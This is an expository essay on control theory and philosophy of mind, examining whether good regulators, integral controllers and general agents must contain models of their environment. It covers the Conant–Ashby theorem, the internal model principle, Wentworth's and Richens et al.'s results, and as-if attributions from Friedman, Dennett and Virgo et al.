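The best-known attempt to prove that successful control requires a model is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), by Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. They claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". They added that, so far as the brain regulates survival successfully and efficiently, it must learn by forming models of its environment.

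In their theorem, S is the state of the system under control, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible, which means that the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes H(Z) is one in which R is a function of S. "Being a model" here means only that the regulator always does the same thing when the system is in the same state.

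Suppose, for example, that cold and mild nights are equally likely, and that a heater has three settings. The room's temperature in the morning depends on both:

| | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Mild night | 17 | 20 | 23 |

A regulator that picks "high" on cold nights and "low" on mild ones always gets 20 degrees, so H(Z) is zero. If it picked "low" on one cold night in four, the room would be at 17 degrees one morning in eight, and H(Z) would rise to 0.54 bits.

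The proof generalizes this. Suppose that in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Moving a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only when the alternatives have the same outcome. For instance, it might toss a coin to choose between two identical heaters. Fixing a single action for each state removes this variation without changing the outcomes, and makes the regulator's action a function of S.

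Conant and Ashby admitted that the coin-tossing regulator is as successful as the simple one, and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The "every" in their title is therefore wrong, as Virgo and colleagues point out. Thobani adds that a regulator with some randomness might be easier to build, so one without randomness isn't obviously simpler in any sense that matters to a designer.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A regulator that picks "low" on cold nights and "off" on mild ones keeps the room at 17 degrees every morning, and its H(Z) is zero too. Conant and Ashby may have thought that keeping the outcome within a narrow range was the hard part and that choosing the range was a matter of taste. That is a reasonable view of engineering, but the theorem then applies equally to regulators that reliably produce the wrong result.

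The more serious problem is that a function can ignore its input. In Thobani's example, a golfer is putting. S is the hole's location, and R is the putter's angle, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The simplest good regulator keeps the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. This angle is a function of the hole's location because every location maps to 63 degrees. The putter therefore satisfies the theorem's definition of a model, even though its angle gives no information about where the hole is.

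The theorem guarantees only that there is a function, and even a good regulator in a demanding task may have one that merges most of the system's states. The point therefore does not depend on the golf example, where the task needs no regulation. In the heating example, the setting does reveal whether the night is cold, but this follows from the table of temperatures, not from the theorem.

The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to S, and it doesn't cover how the regulator gets or stores information. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the resulting error. In their example, a cow's nervous system senses cold air at the skin and generates heat before the blood has cooled, while a centre in the brain that responds to error serves as a reserve. They called control by error "primitive and demonstrably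 inferior", because it can never remove all the variation, and mostly set it aside. Ordinary thermostats control by error, so the theorem was not mainly about the devices that Kennaway had in mind.

People still cite the strong reading, though the theorem's proof doesn't seem to support it. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) attributes to Conant and Ashby the view that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system it regulates. Thobani found an advice paper for new robotics students that cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and says that what the paper shows is debated.

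*The Algorithmic Regulator* tries to get a better theorem by measuring success as a drop in the Kolmogorov complexity of the record that the world produces:

Δ = K(unregulated record) − K(regulated record)

The paper proves that a larger Δ more strongly favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of information. It is therefore reasonable to treat success as evidence of shared information, but shared information is the least demanding of the definitions of a model.

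### How an integral controller stores the cold

Control engineers have a stronger result, which they call the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a version for linear systems in 1976. An integral controller is the simplest example. Take the proportional controller from the thermostat discussion and add a state z that accumulates the error:

o = c(r − p) + z

dz/dt = g(r − p)

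As before, let k = 1, c = 4, r = 20 and d = −2, so that the cold takes away two degrees an hour. The constant g fixes how quickly z builds up, and here it is 4. If the room is at 20 degrees and z is at zero when the cold sets in, the equations give:

| Hours | Room temperature | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| ½ | 19.63 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 19.73 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 19.93 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 19.99 | 1.97 |

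The room must return to 20 and z must settle at 2, because z keeps changing as long as there is any error, and once the error is gone, only z is left to supply the two degrees an hour. The proportional controller left the room at 19.5, and you could work out the cold from that reading. Now the sensor reads 20, as it would on a mild night when the room needs no heat, so z is the only trace of the cold in the controller.

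An observer can tell, without opening the case, that something like z exists. At the same reading of 20 degrees, the output is 2 on a cold night and 0 on a mild one. A device that responded only to its current reading would give the same output on both nights, so this device must have some internal state that differs between them.

A constant disturbance follows a very simple rule, dd/dt = 0. When there is no error, z follows the same rule, dz/dt = 0. Francis and Wonham generalized this match. Suppose that the heat loss swings between zero and four degrees an hour over each 24-hour day. The controller with z alone always lags a little behind, and the room keeps swinging about 0.13 degrees either side of 20. To remove the swing, an engineer can add an oscillator made of two more states, x and y, and add x to the output:

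dx/dt = ωy + h(r − p)

dy/dt = −ωx

Here ω sets the oscillator's speed at one cycle per 24 hours, and h is any positive number. While there is an error, the error term adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation. Once the room stays at 20, the error term is zero, and x goes on rising and falling in step with the cold. The engineer has to build in the length of the cycle. If the disturbance had a 25-hour cycle, the room's temperature would never quite stop swinging.

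Perfect control makes the error zero, so a controller that receives only the error gets no further information about the disturbance. Its output still has to vary to cancel the disturbance, so the controller must generate that variation itself. Francis and Wonham proved that a linear controller that removes the error completely, and still does so after small changes in the controlled system, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

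The principle doesn't refute Kennaway's account of ordinary thermostats, because it applies only to perfect control, which they don't achieve. An on-off thermostat lets the room temperature swing by a degree, and a proportional one leaves a constant error. A controller with a weather sensor is also exempt, because it doesn't rely on the error for its information.

### Whether the stored error is a model

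z does fairly well by several of the standards that philosophers apply. It carries information about the heat loss, and the controller uses that information. It can be out of date, as it is for the first few hours of a cold night. It can even run offline to a small extent. If the sensor sticks at exactly 20 degrees, the controller keeps supplying 2 units of heat, which is right until the weather changes. The oscillator is a better candidate because it would keep the heating in step with the daily cycle for days after the sensor stuck. Kennaway would presumably still object to calling z a model, since he counted PID controllers, which contain this integral term, among the devices without models.

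What z stands for is less clear. It settles at −d/k, so a heater half as strong would make it settle at 4 on the same night. And d is the total of everything that heats or cools the room, so a draught that removes two degrees an hour has the same effect on z as cold weather that does the same. "The amount of heating the room needs" therefore describes what z stands for better than "the cold outside". That still seems to be a fact about the room, but the controller cannot work out from a single stored number what would happen if it acted differently, and the oscillator has no way to do this either.

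### The assumptions behind the general principle

Wonham and others later extended the principle beyond linear systems. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind this general version:

1. The world divides into an environment that produces disturbances, a plant (the thing under control) and a controller. The environment develops by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds only to the plant.
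2. Whatever state the whole system starts in, it eventually reaches a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once the system has settled in the target states, the controller's next state depends only on its own present state.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues are doubtful about the last two. Many controllers violate the third, including any that must react to noise to keep the system within a margin of error. An on-off thermostat with a target of 20 to 21 degrees is similar, since it must respond to its sensor at either end of the range. They find the fourth hard to justify in practice. Two integral controllers heating the same room would violate it, because they could split the heating in different proportions depending on their history.

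The first three assumptions are enough to prove that the settled controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. Adding the fourth assumption gives the usual conclusion that the controller models the environment. Here, the controller models something if a rule assigns a controller state to each state of that thing, and the controller's state changes to match. For example, if the weather moves from one state to another, the controller moves from the state assigned to the first to the state assigned to the second.

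The rule may assign the same controller state to many states of the environment, so a controller that never changes state would qualify as having a model. Baltieri and colleagues accept that their definition allows such trivial models. They also stress that the model in their theorem is a map between two systems, which exists in a designer's or theorist's description. They contrast this with a more explicit internal model, an actual mechanism inside the controller. The integral controller has such a mechanism, because z is a physical quantity that an engineer can identify, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one in general.

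The explainer *The Internal Model Principle* summarizes the general result more bluntly. If two systems develop together and one of them runs by itself, then at some level of detail the two match state for state, and this match can be called a "model". A commenter asked the author whether the theorem just assumes its conclusion. The author said that sounded about right, but added that Wonham and his colleagues think the assumptions hold naturally when a real controller is doing its job. This defence is fair for the integral controller but much less convincing for the cases that Thobani constructs.

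### The bicycle and the rock

Thobani uses a version of the principle by Wonham that also assumes the controller's states, observed over time, would reveal which state the environment started in. This assumption rules out the golf putter, because the controller must now be in a different state for each state of the environment. The principle then counts a controller as having an internal model if its states match the environment's one to one and its next state follows from its present one. Thobani argues that things with no model can meet both criteria.

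His first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The environment is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame, and the "controller" is the spring. The state of the ground is its height and the change in height at the next step. Regulation is perfect whenever the ground is level. He stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one until it falls below 0.1, after which the ground is flat. If the first rise is 0.8, the heights are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and then stay at 1.55.

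Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so each ground height corresponds to a different spring length. The ground's present state determines its next state, so the spring's present state also determines its next one. When the ground is level, nothing disturbs the spring, and its length stays the same. The bicycle therefore satisfies both the principle's assumptions and its criteria for a model.

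Yet the spring doesn't use its length to predict the ground or to work out what to do. The ground pushes it into each new position. Nor can anyone run the spring offline, since all its information about the ground comes from the ground itself, moment by moment. The frame ends up level only because the ground does, so it may seem odd to call this regulation. That oddness supports Thobani's point that the assumptions don't require the controller to be responsible for the success.

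A defender could repair the principle by requiring that the environment have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. A controller that still matched the environment would then have to do so by itself, which excludes the spring. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle as proof that the brain needs models do not check whether this stricter condition holds. He also describes a system that meets the condition and still has no model.

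In a hypothetical example, waves that alternate between high and low hit a beach at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. At time 0, a wave hits a rock. A high wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock stays there, unaffected by later waves. It also contains a clock, perhaps a regular pattern of radiation, that is in a different state at each time. The rock's full state is its location and the state of its clock.

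If the first wave was high, the rock is on the beach, and the waves are high at even times and low at odd ones. If the first was low, the rock is on the seabed, and the pattern is reversed. We can sort the rock's states into group A, which contains "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", and group B, which contains the rest. The rock is then in group A whenever the wave is high and in group B whenever the wave is low. It moves from A to B and back without any influence from the waves, so it satisfies even the stricter criteria.

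Thobani gives two reasons why the rock still has no model of the waves. The first is that the rock doesn't use the match for anything. The second is that a person couldn't normally use the match either, because the groups are defined by which wave they go with. To find out which group the rock is in, the person would have to know the wave already or consult an infinitely long list of clock states.

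The second reason doesn't quite work for this rock. "On the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd one" is a short rule, and someone who could count the clock's ticks could use it to forecast the waves. The reason works much better for more complicated environments, where the grouping might have no description shorter than the full list. Limiting the description length of the grouping rule would exclude those cases, which is a good use for compression. But the rock and its alternating waves would still meet that limit, so excluding them requires Thobani's first reason, that the rock doesn't use the match.

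### A narrow channel that forces a model

Another approach is to find tasks that a system cannot do well unless it stores the right information. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, took this approach in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021). He thought Conant and Ashby had shown only that the simplest optimal regulators are *equivalent* to ones that first work out the state of the system they regulate and then act on it. He wanted conditions under which a regulator must actually do something like this.

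In his version, the regulator first receives some data, X, about the state of the system, S. It can't keep all of X, so it stores a summary, M. Then it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task, and it has to act using only M and Y.

Suppose a caretaker reads the evening weather report and leaves a note for a colleague who works the next morning. If the colleague only has to decide whether to grit the paths, the note need only say "grit" or "don't grit". But suppose someone may offer the colleague a bet on frost at any odds. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of frost is above 35 per cent, the colleague should decline it when the report gives 30 per cent and accept it when the report gives 40. The note therefore has to distinguish 30 per cent from 40, and the same argument applies to any other two probabilities. It doesn't have to record the report's wording, because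 two reports that give the same probability call for the same decisions.

Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. The posterior here is the set of probabilities that X gives to the possible states of S. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally, that M contains no more information than the regulator needs, and that the tasks are varied enough that any two different posteriors require different actions in at least one task. To keep the proof simple, he also assumes that there is only one best strategy. When two posteriors differ, the best strategy differs, and since the strategy depends on X only through M, M must differ too. When two posteriors are the same, M is the same, because any difference would be information the regulator doesn't need. So M matches the posterior exactly, up to a change of labels.

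For a system with imperfect information, Wentworth measured success by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. He was unsure whether Conant and Ashby's entropy measure would give a similar result, even without the second round. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

This result is much better than the original because M is a part of the system that the system uses, and it has to work when X is no longer available. It also explains why a thermostat doesn't need a model, since it has one task and its sensor is always available when it needs to act. But Wentworth assumes where the model is. The theorem starts with a system whose information passes through a known channel, and an observer who sees only behaviour may not know whether one exists. The requirement that M be minimal also excludes many real systems, which store more than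 they need. If M stores extra details, it still determines the posterior but doesn't match it one to one.

The theorem doesn't specify the form of M either. The caretaker's note could give the chance of frost in words, numbers or a private code, as long as the colleague knows how to act on it. Anderson pointed out the same freedom in the debate about mental images.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

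In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove a theorem that relies on behaviour alone. They asked whether an AI system could pursue a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticises researchers for using "world model" for anything from a simulator to a video generator. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state of the environment to another.

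The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and does not act at random. People can give it goals such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually", chain these into sequences, and join sequences with "or". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for instance, its chance must be at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

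The procedure for recovering the probabilities works by offering the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose a robot lives in a building where a sticky door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and an experimenter wants to find this figure from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then push the closed door on ten occasions, with the door opening at most r times;
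- turn right first, then push the closed door on ten occasions, with the door opening more than r times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so when r is 2, the best robot turns right. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so when r is 3, it turns left. The experimenter can tell from this switch in the robot's first turn, without watching any pushes, that the probability of the door opening on each push is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, the switch comes between 29 and 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and result.

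An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability, where P is the true one, is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. It is slightly lower for an agent with δ = 0.9, which might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if the agent does so for goals with a depth of 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a certain effect once in a thousand times, the error with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be nearly five times the effect's probability, so the agent need not have learned much about that effect.

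The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only results that must come immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If it pushes a door because pushing works more often than pulling, pushing might succeed 90 per cent of the time or 3 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful limit on the probabilities from the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent. The thermostat is similar. It compares a reading with a setting and acts at once, and it would act the same way if the heater were somewhat stronger.

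They also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The method's tolerance of such failures is encouraging, although a 20-state environment is tiny compared with anything a real robot would face.

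The main follow-up so far, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their environment. The model one can recover from a randomizing agent is less accurate, and the theorem for such agents requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and then does its best, always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nobody can learn anything about the door from its turns. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can have a narrower range of goals than the original theorem suggests.

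### Whether the recovered model is in the agent

Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to its actions. They also say they have not shown that the agent uses the model for anything such as planning. Readers could easily take the word "contain" in the paper's title to mean that the model is a distinct part of the agent.

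Their result does avoid the problem with Thobani's rock. One had to know about the waves to find the groups of rock states that matched them. The procedure for recovering the door's probability doesn't use the true probability, and it is the same for every agent and environment of the right kind. So the figure of 30 per cent must have come from the robot, not the experimenter, and whatever inside the robot determines its choices must carry that information.

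This information needn't be stored as a model that the robot could run, however. The proof uses only a small set of goals, and an engineer could build a robot just for the ten-push goals about the door. This robot would have directions for reaching the door and a list of which way to turn for each value of r, with right for 0, 1 or 2 and left otherwise. A second robot might store the figure 0.3 and calculate the chances for each goal it receives. Both would make the same choices about those goals, and an experimenter would recover the same range from both. Only the second could use what it stores to work out the consequences of an action it had never tried to plan for.

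Giving the robots new goals would distinguish them, since the list doesn't help with twenty pushes. Richens and colleagues could reply that this is why their theorem is about *general* agents. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent of a reasonable size could store an answer for each one. Shieber made the same argument from size in reply to Block, and it has the same weakness, which is that it leaves open whether the agent is simulating its environment one step at a time or using a shortcut nobody has thought of.

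The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it gives the same answer for any two behaviourally equivalent agents. If "contains a world model" means that someone can recover the probabilities from an agent's choices, then behaviour is by definition enough to determine whether an agent contains one, as premise 3 requires. The phrase could instead mean that the agent has a part that stands for the environment and that it uses to predict what will happen. In that case, the theorem gives good evidence that the agent has the necessary information, but not that it has such a part.

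The recovered model can also omit causal information that matters for interventions. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two simultaneous state variables, one of which affects the other. An agent that knows how its actions change the pair can achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing which variable affects the other. The same difficulty arose for code lengths in the example of the flagpole and its shadow. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent must learn the causal direction if it has to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes to the environment itself.

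In practice, an experimenter would also have to return the same agent to the same state before giving it each new goal. This is easy with a computer program, which they can copy and restart. With a person or an animal, each trial may change what the next one measures, as Moore found with his machines.

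## Models attributed "as if"

An experimenter who recovers the 30 per cent figure from the robot's turns can at least say that the robot behaves *as if* it knew how often the door opens. People use this phrase to attribute a model without committing to a particular mechanism. An as-if model is one that an observer attributes to a system because the system behaves as a system with that model would. People mean several different things by "as if", and the strength of the attribution depends on which meaning they intend.

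### Friedman's billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman defended as-if hypotheses in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations for the paths of the balls, judges the angles accurately by eye and instantly calculates the best shot. He didn't believe that players do this, but he trusted the hypothesis because anyone who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

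Friedman made the same point about trees, whose leaves grow as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight and knew the relevant physics. The hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves don't seek or know anything, but Friedman thought this was irrelevant because the hypothesis is only about where leaves are dense. He mainly wanted to defend the economic theory that firms act as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. He compared testing this theory by asking businessmen how they make decisions to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

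Friedman held that a theory has to fit only "the class of phenomena the hypothesis is designed to explain". This resembles premise 3 of the argument from prediction, which restricts the relevant observations to behaviour. But he concluded only that someone who wants to predict a billiard player's shots needn't care whether the player's head contains equations. His method therefore justifies using as-if models but doesn't support inferring from them what a system contains.

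Friedman also explained why as-if hypotheses can succeed when they are literally false. Firms that happen to act profitably grow, and the others lose resources, whatever their managers were thinking. Similarly, leaves grow better where there is more sun. He preferred this explanation to the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight because it belongs to a more general theory, which covers more phenomena and has survived more tests. So even he favoured the account of how leaves actually grow once the evidence extended beyond the density of leaves.

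The billiard player could lose out to a better theory in the same way. On a table with slower cloth, someone who really calculated each shot could change the figure for friction and play well immediately, while someone who relied on habit would need practice. (Friedman's own position may have been subtler than this. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman’s F53*, argues that readers have seriously misread the essay.)

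### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) illustrates them with a housekeeping robot. From the physical stance, one predicts the robot's movements from its gears and other parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designers built it to do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a rule of thumb for attributing beliefs to a system, Dennett suggested assuming that it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.

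The stance works very well on people. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, which you could never do by tracing the light from the brick to their eyes and the signals through their nerves.

Dennett thought beliefs were real and not just useful for prediction, but he doubted that they were separate things in the head, like cells or blood vessels. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he explained this middle position with pictures made of ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Random noise then reverses some of the dots.

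Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead describe the bars briefly and then identify the exceptions. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if the noise has reversed one dot in a hundred, and about 730 if it has reversed one in four. If it has reversed half of them, the exceptions take the full 900 bits, and describing the bars only adds to the total. Dennett counts a pattern as real if *some* description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. On his view, a belief is part of a real pattern in what a person does.

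Such a pattern can be worth knowing about even when every part of the system is visible. In John Conway's Game of Life, a single rule switches the cells of a grid on or off according to the state of their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could see every cell and use the rule to predict the grid's whole future, but would have to follow trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. If the observer realized that the grid was playing chess, they could instead predict its next move by looking for a good one.

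Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called an industrial-strength realist, thought beliefs were real only if the brain contains matching structures, like sentences in an inner language. The program that printed Dennett's pictures has something similar, an instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. Dennett then made bars by a different process, which first scattered black dots most thickly around five lines. It then repeatedly chose a small group of neighbouring dots at random and turned the whole group to its majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although no instruction specified them. Dennett thought the brain might produce the appearance of definite beliefs in a similar way.

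Someone looking closely can tell the two sorts of picture apart, because the second process more often puts an edge slightly out of place. Dennett thought it could be reasonable to ignore this and call both pictures "bars". That is fair if the aim is to describe the pictures briefly, but the misplaced edges are the most valuable evidence in the pictures of how they were made.

Dennett also thought that two different patterns could be equally real in the same data. In his example, Jones and Brown both get rich by betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong. Brown uses a more complicated rule that captures some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes. Suppose Jones's rule takes 50 bits to state and is wrong about one dot in four, while Brown's takes 250 bits and is wrong about one in twenty. Brown then needs about half a bit less per dot to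 record his errors, so his total description is shorter after about 380 dots.

So we can use description length to choose between them, but Dennett was also counting the work of using a rule, and Jones can place more bets in the same time. Dennett then imagined two accounts of one woman's beliefs that do equally well in the long run but disagree about some of her most important decisions, where each account is sometimes right. He held that no deeper fact would then determine which beliefs she really had. If such cases exist, the conclusion of the argument from prediction is incomplete, because there may be no single account that best predicts and compresses the behaviour.

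### Three readings of "as if"

The statement that a thermostat behaves as if it believed the room was cold could therefore mean at least three things.

| Reading | What it claims about the thermostat | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful fiction | Pretending that it has the belief is a convenient way to predict it | A more convenient way to predict it |
| Real pattern in behaviour | Its behaviour has a regularity that the description captures in fewer bits than a listing | The description saves no bits |
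| Hypothesis about mechanism | Some part of it stands for the room's being cold and makes the heating come on | A search inside that finds no such part |

On the usual reading of Friedman's essay, his billiard player is a useful fiction. Dennett defends real patterns, and Fodor makes a hypothesis about mechanism. The boundary between fictions and real patterns is not always clear. When Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, one critic objected because centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and another because they are obviously real.

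If a description compresses a system's behaviour, that is direct evidence of a pattern in the behaviour. It may also make some mechanism inside the system more probable, but the argument from prediction works only if it settles what the system contains. Someone who defends an as-if claim as a modest remark about behaviour, and later relies on it as a finding about the system's parts, has changed the claim.

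The distinction also affects predictions about unfamiliar situations. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a description in terms of beliefs and goals might fit everything an AI system has done so far, but that this alone gives no reason to expect it to fit in circumstances nobody has observed. He thought that predictions about new circumstances need something more, such as details of how the system works. jbkjr replied that one could demand a description that also works in new circumstances, but agreed that building one requires assumptions about what produces the behaviour. Another commenter, Chris Leong, gave the example of a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet controls it. Describing the ball in terms of beliefs and goals might work very well until somebody removes the magnet.

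### Beliefs for every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem about regulators that defines as-if beliefs exactly. It concerns an agent and an environment that change in steps, without randomness. At each step, the agent's inner state determines its action. The environment responds by moving to a new state and sending the agent a sensor value. That value and the agent's old state together determine the agent's new state.

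An observer first chooses a *good set*, which contains every pair of agent state and environment state that counts as success. For a thermostat, it might contain all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set such that if the present pair belongs to it, so does the next one. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. It will always succeed if it starts from a pair in the regulating set, but may not if it starts from any other pair.

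The observer also needs a *belief map*, a rule ψ that assigns to each inner state x the set ψ(x) of environment states that the agent supposedly thinks possible. To see which belief maps make sense, imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). She knows what action the agent takes, receives the sensor value s, and works out which states the environment could now be in. The belief map is *consistent* if the agent's next belief always includes all of those states:

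update(ψ(x), action, s) ⊆ ψ(next inner state)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The agent's new belief may be vaguer than the person's conclusion, as if the agent had forgotten something, but it must not rule out a state that she would still consider possible.

For any good regulator, the observer can make a consistent belief map by letting ψ(x) contain every environment state that is paired with x in the regulating set. If an environment state is in ψ(x), its pair with x is in the regulating set, and the pair one step later is too, because the system cannot leave the set. The new environment state is therefore in the set that ψ assigns to the agent's new inner state, as consistency requires. Since the regulating set lies within the good set, the agent also "believes" at every step that it is succeeding. The converse also holds, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer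 can interpret it this way.

Consider an agent that has to point at a lamp. The lamp switches between left and right every second. The agent has no sensors and only two inner states, A and B. It points left in A and right in B, and switches between them every second. The good set contains the pairs in which it points at the lamp, (A, left) and (B, right). Each of these leads to the other, so they also form a regulating set. The belief map is then

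ψ(A) = {left}, ψ(B) = {right}

In state A, the agent counts as certain that the lamp is on the left. A person who was certain of this would expect it to be on the right a second later. The agent will then be in state B, where the map assigns it the belief that the lamp is on the right.

If the agent starts in A while the lamp is on the right, it will point the wrong way forever, because it has no sensor that could correct it. The belief map still describes it as certain of the lamp's position, so as-if beliefs can be false.

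The agent fits some of the stricter definitions better than one might expect. Its inner state changes in step with the lamp and determines where it points, whereas the position of Thobani's rock matched the waves but had no effect. The agent also works without input from the lamp, but only because it never receives any, so Kennaway could reasonably reply that it is a clock with a pointer.

### The doorstop and the thermostat

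Virgo and colleagues contrast two extremes, a doorstop and a detective. The doorstop has only one relevant inner state, that of existing. If it does its job, the theorem applies, and an observer can interpret it as believing that the world is in one of the states in the regulating set. This belief could be very detailed, but it never changes, because the doorstop's state never does. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and don't think we need to take it seriously. The golf putter that satisfied Conant and Ashby's theorem at a fixed angle is similar. A detective, however, eliminates suspects as the clues come in, so one would expect the attributed beliefs to change with what the detective has found out.

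An ordinary thermostat comes between them. Suppose a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees, rising by one degree a minute with the heating on and falling by one with it off. Each minute, the thermostat reads the new temperature and turns the heating on at 20 or below and off at 21 or above. Let the good set be the temperatures from 19 to 22. One regulating set pairs "on" with 19 and 20, and "off" with 21 and 22. The observer can then say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 when the heating is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off.

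When the heating is on, the belief attributed to the thermostat is that the temperature is 19 or 20. A person with that belief would expect the next temperature to be 20 or 21. If the reading is 20, she knows the temperature exactly. The thermostat gets the same reading but retains only that the room is on the cold side, so it leaves the heating on and its attributed belief is again "19 or 20".

This model is not trivial, because its content depends on whether the heating is on. However, it probably wouldn't have ended the 2009 discussion. Everyone there knew that the heating is on when the room is cold, and the belief map restates this in terms of belief. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their belief and goal maps are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". They also say that their models arise from a system's dynamics and are not meant to explain them. Kennaway was asking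 whether the thermostat works *by means of* a model, which is a question about explanation.

### What the observer chooses and what the system fixes

An observer who applies the theorem must choose the boundary between the agent and its environment, the agent's goal, and the regulating set that describes how the agent pursues that goal. The observer may even attribute beliefs about an imaginary environment, which would make sense for an animal outside its natural habitat. For these reasons, Virgo and colleagues hold that the attributed beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

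The beliefs we attribute to the lamp agent can depend on the goal we choose for it. Suppose another observer decides that the agent is trying to point *away* from the lamp. The good set is now (A, right) and (B, left), which is also a regulating set. This observer says that in state A the agent believes the lamp is on the right and points left to avoid it. The two observers agree about every movement the agent will make, but attribute opposite beliefs to it. If the agent is pointing at the lamp, the first observer considers it successful and the second considers it permanently mistaken.

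But an observer can't attribute just any beliefs to the agent. For each of the agent's two states, a belief map can assign left, right, both or neither, so there are 16 possible maps. Only four are consistent with a lamp that alternates. An observer can't say, for example, that the agent always believes the lamp is on the left, because anyone who believed that now would expect it on the right in a second. Two of the four consistent maps are the observers' maps. Another assigns both sides to both states, so the agent never has any idea where the lamp is. The last assigns neither side to either state, which Virgo and colleagues would call absurd, since no state of the world would fit the agent's beliefs.

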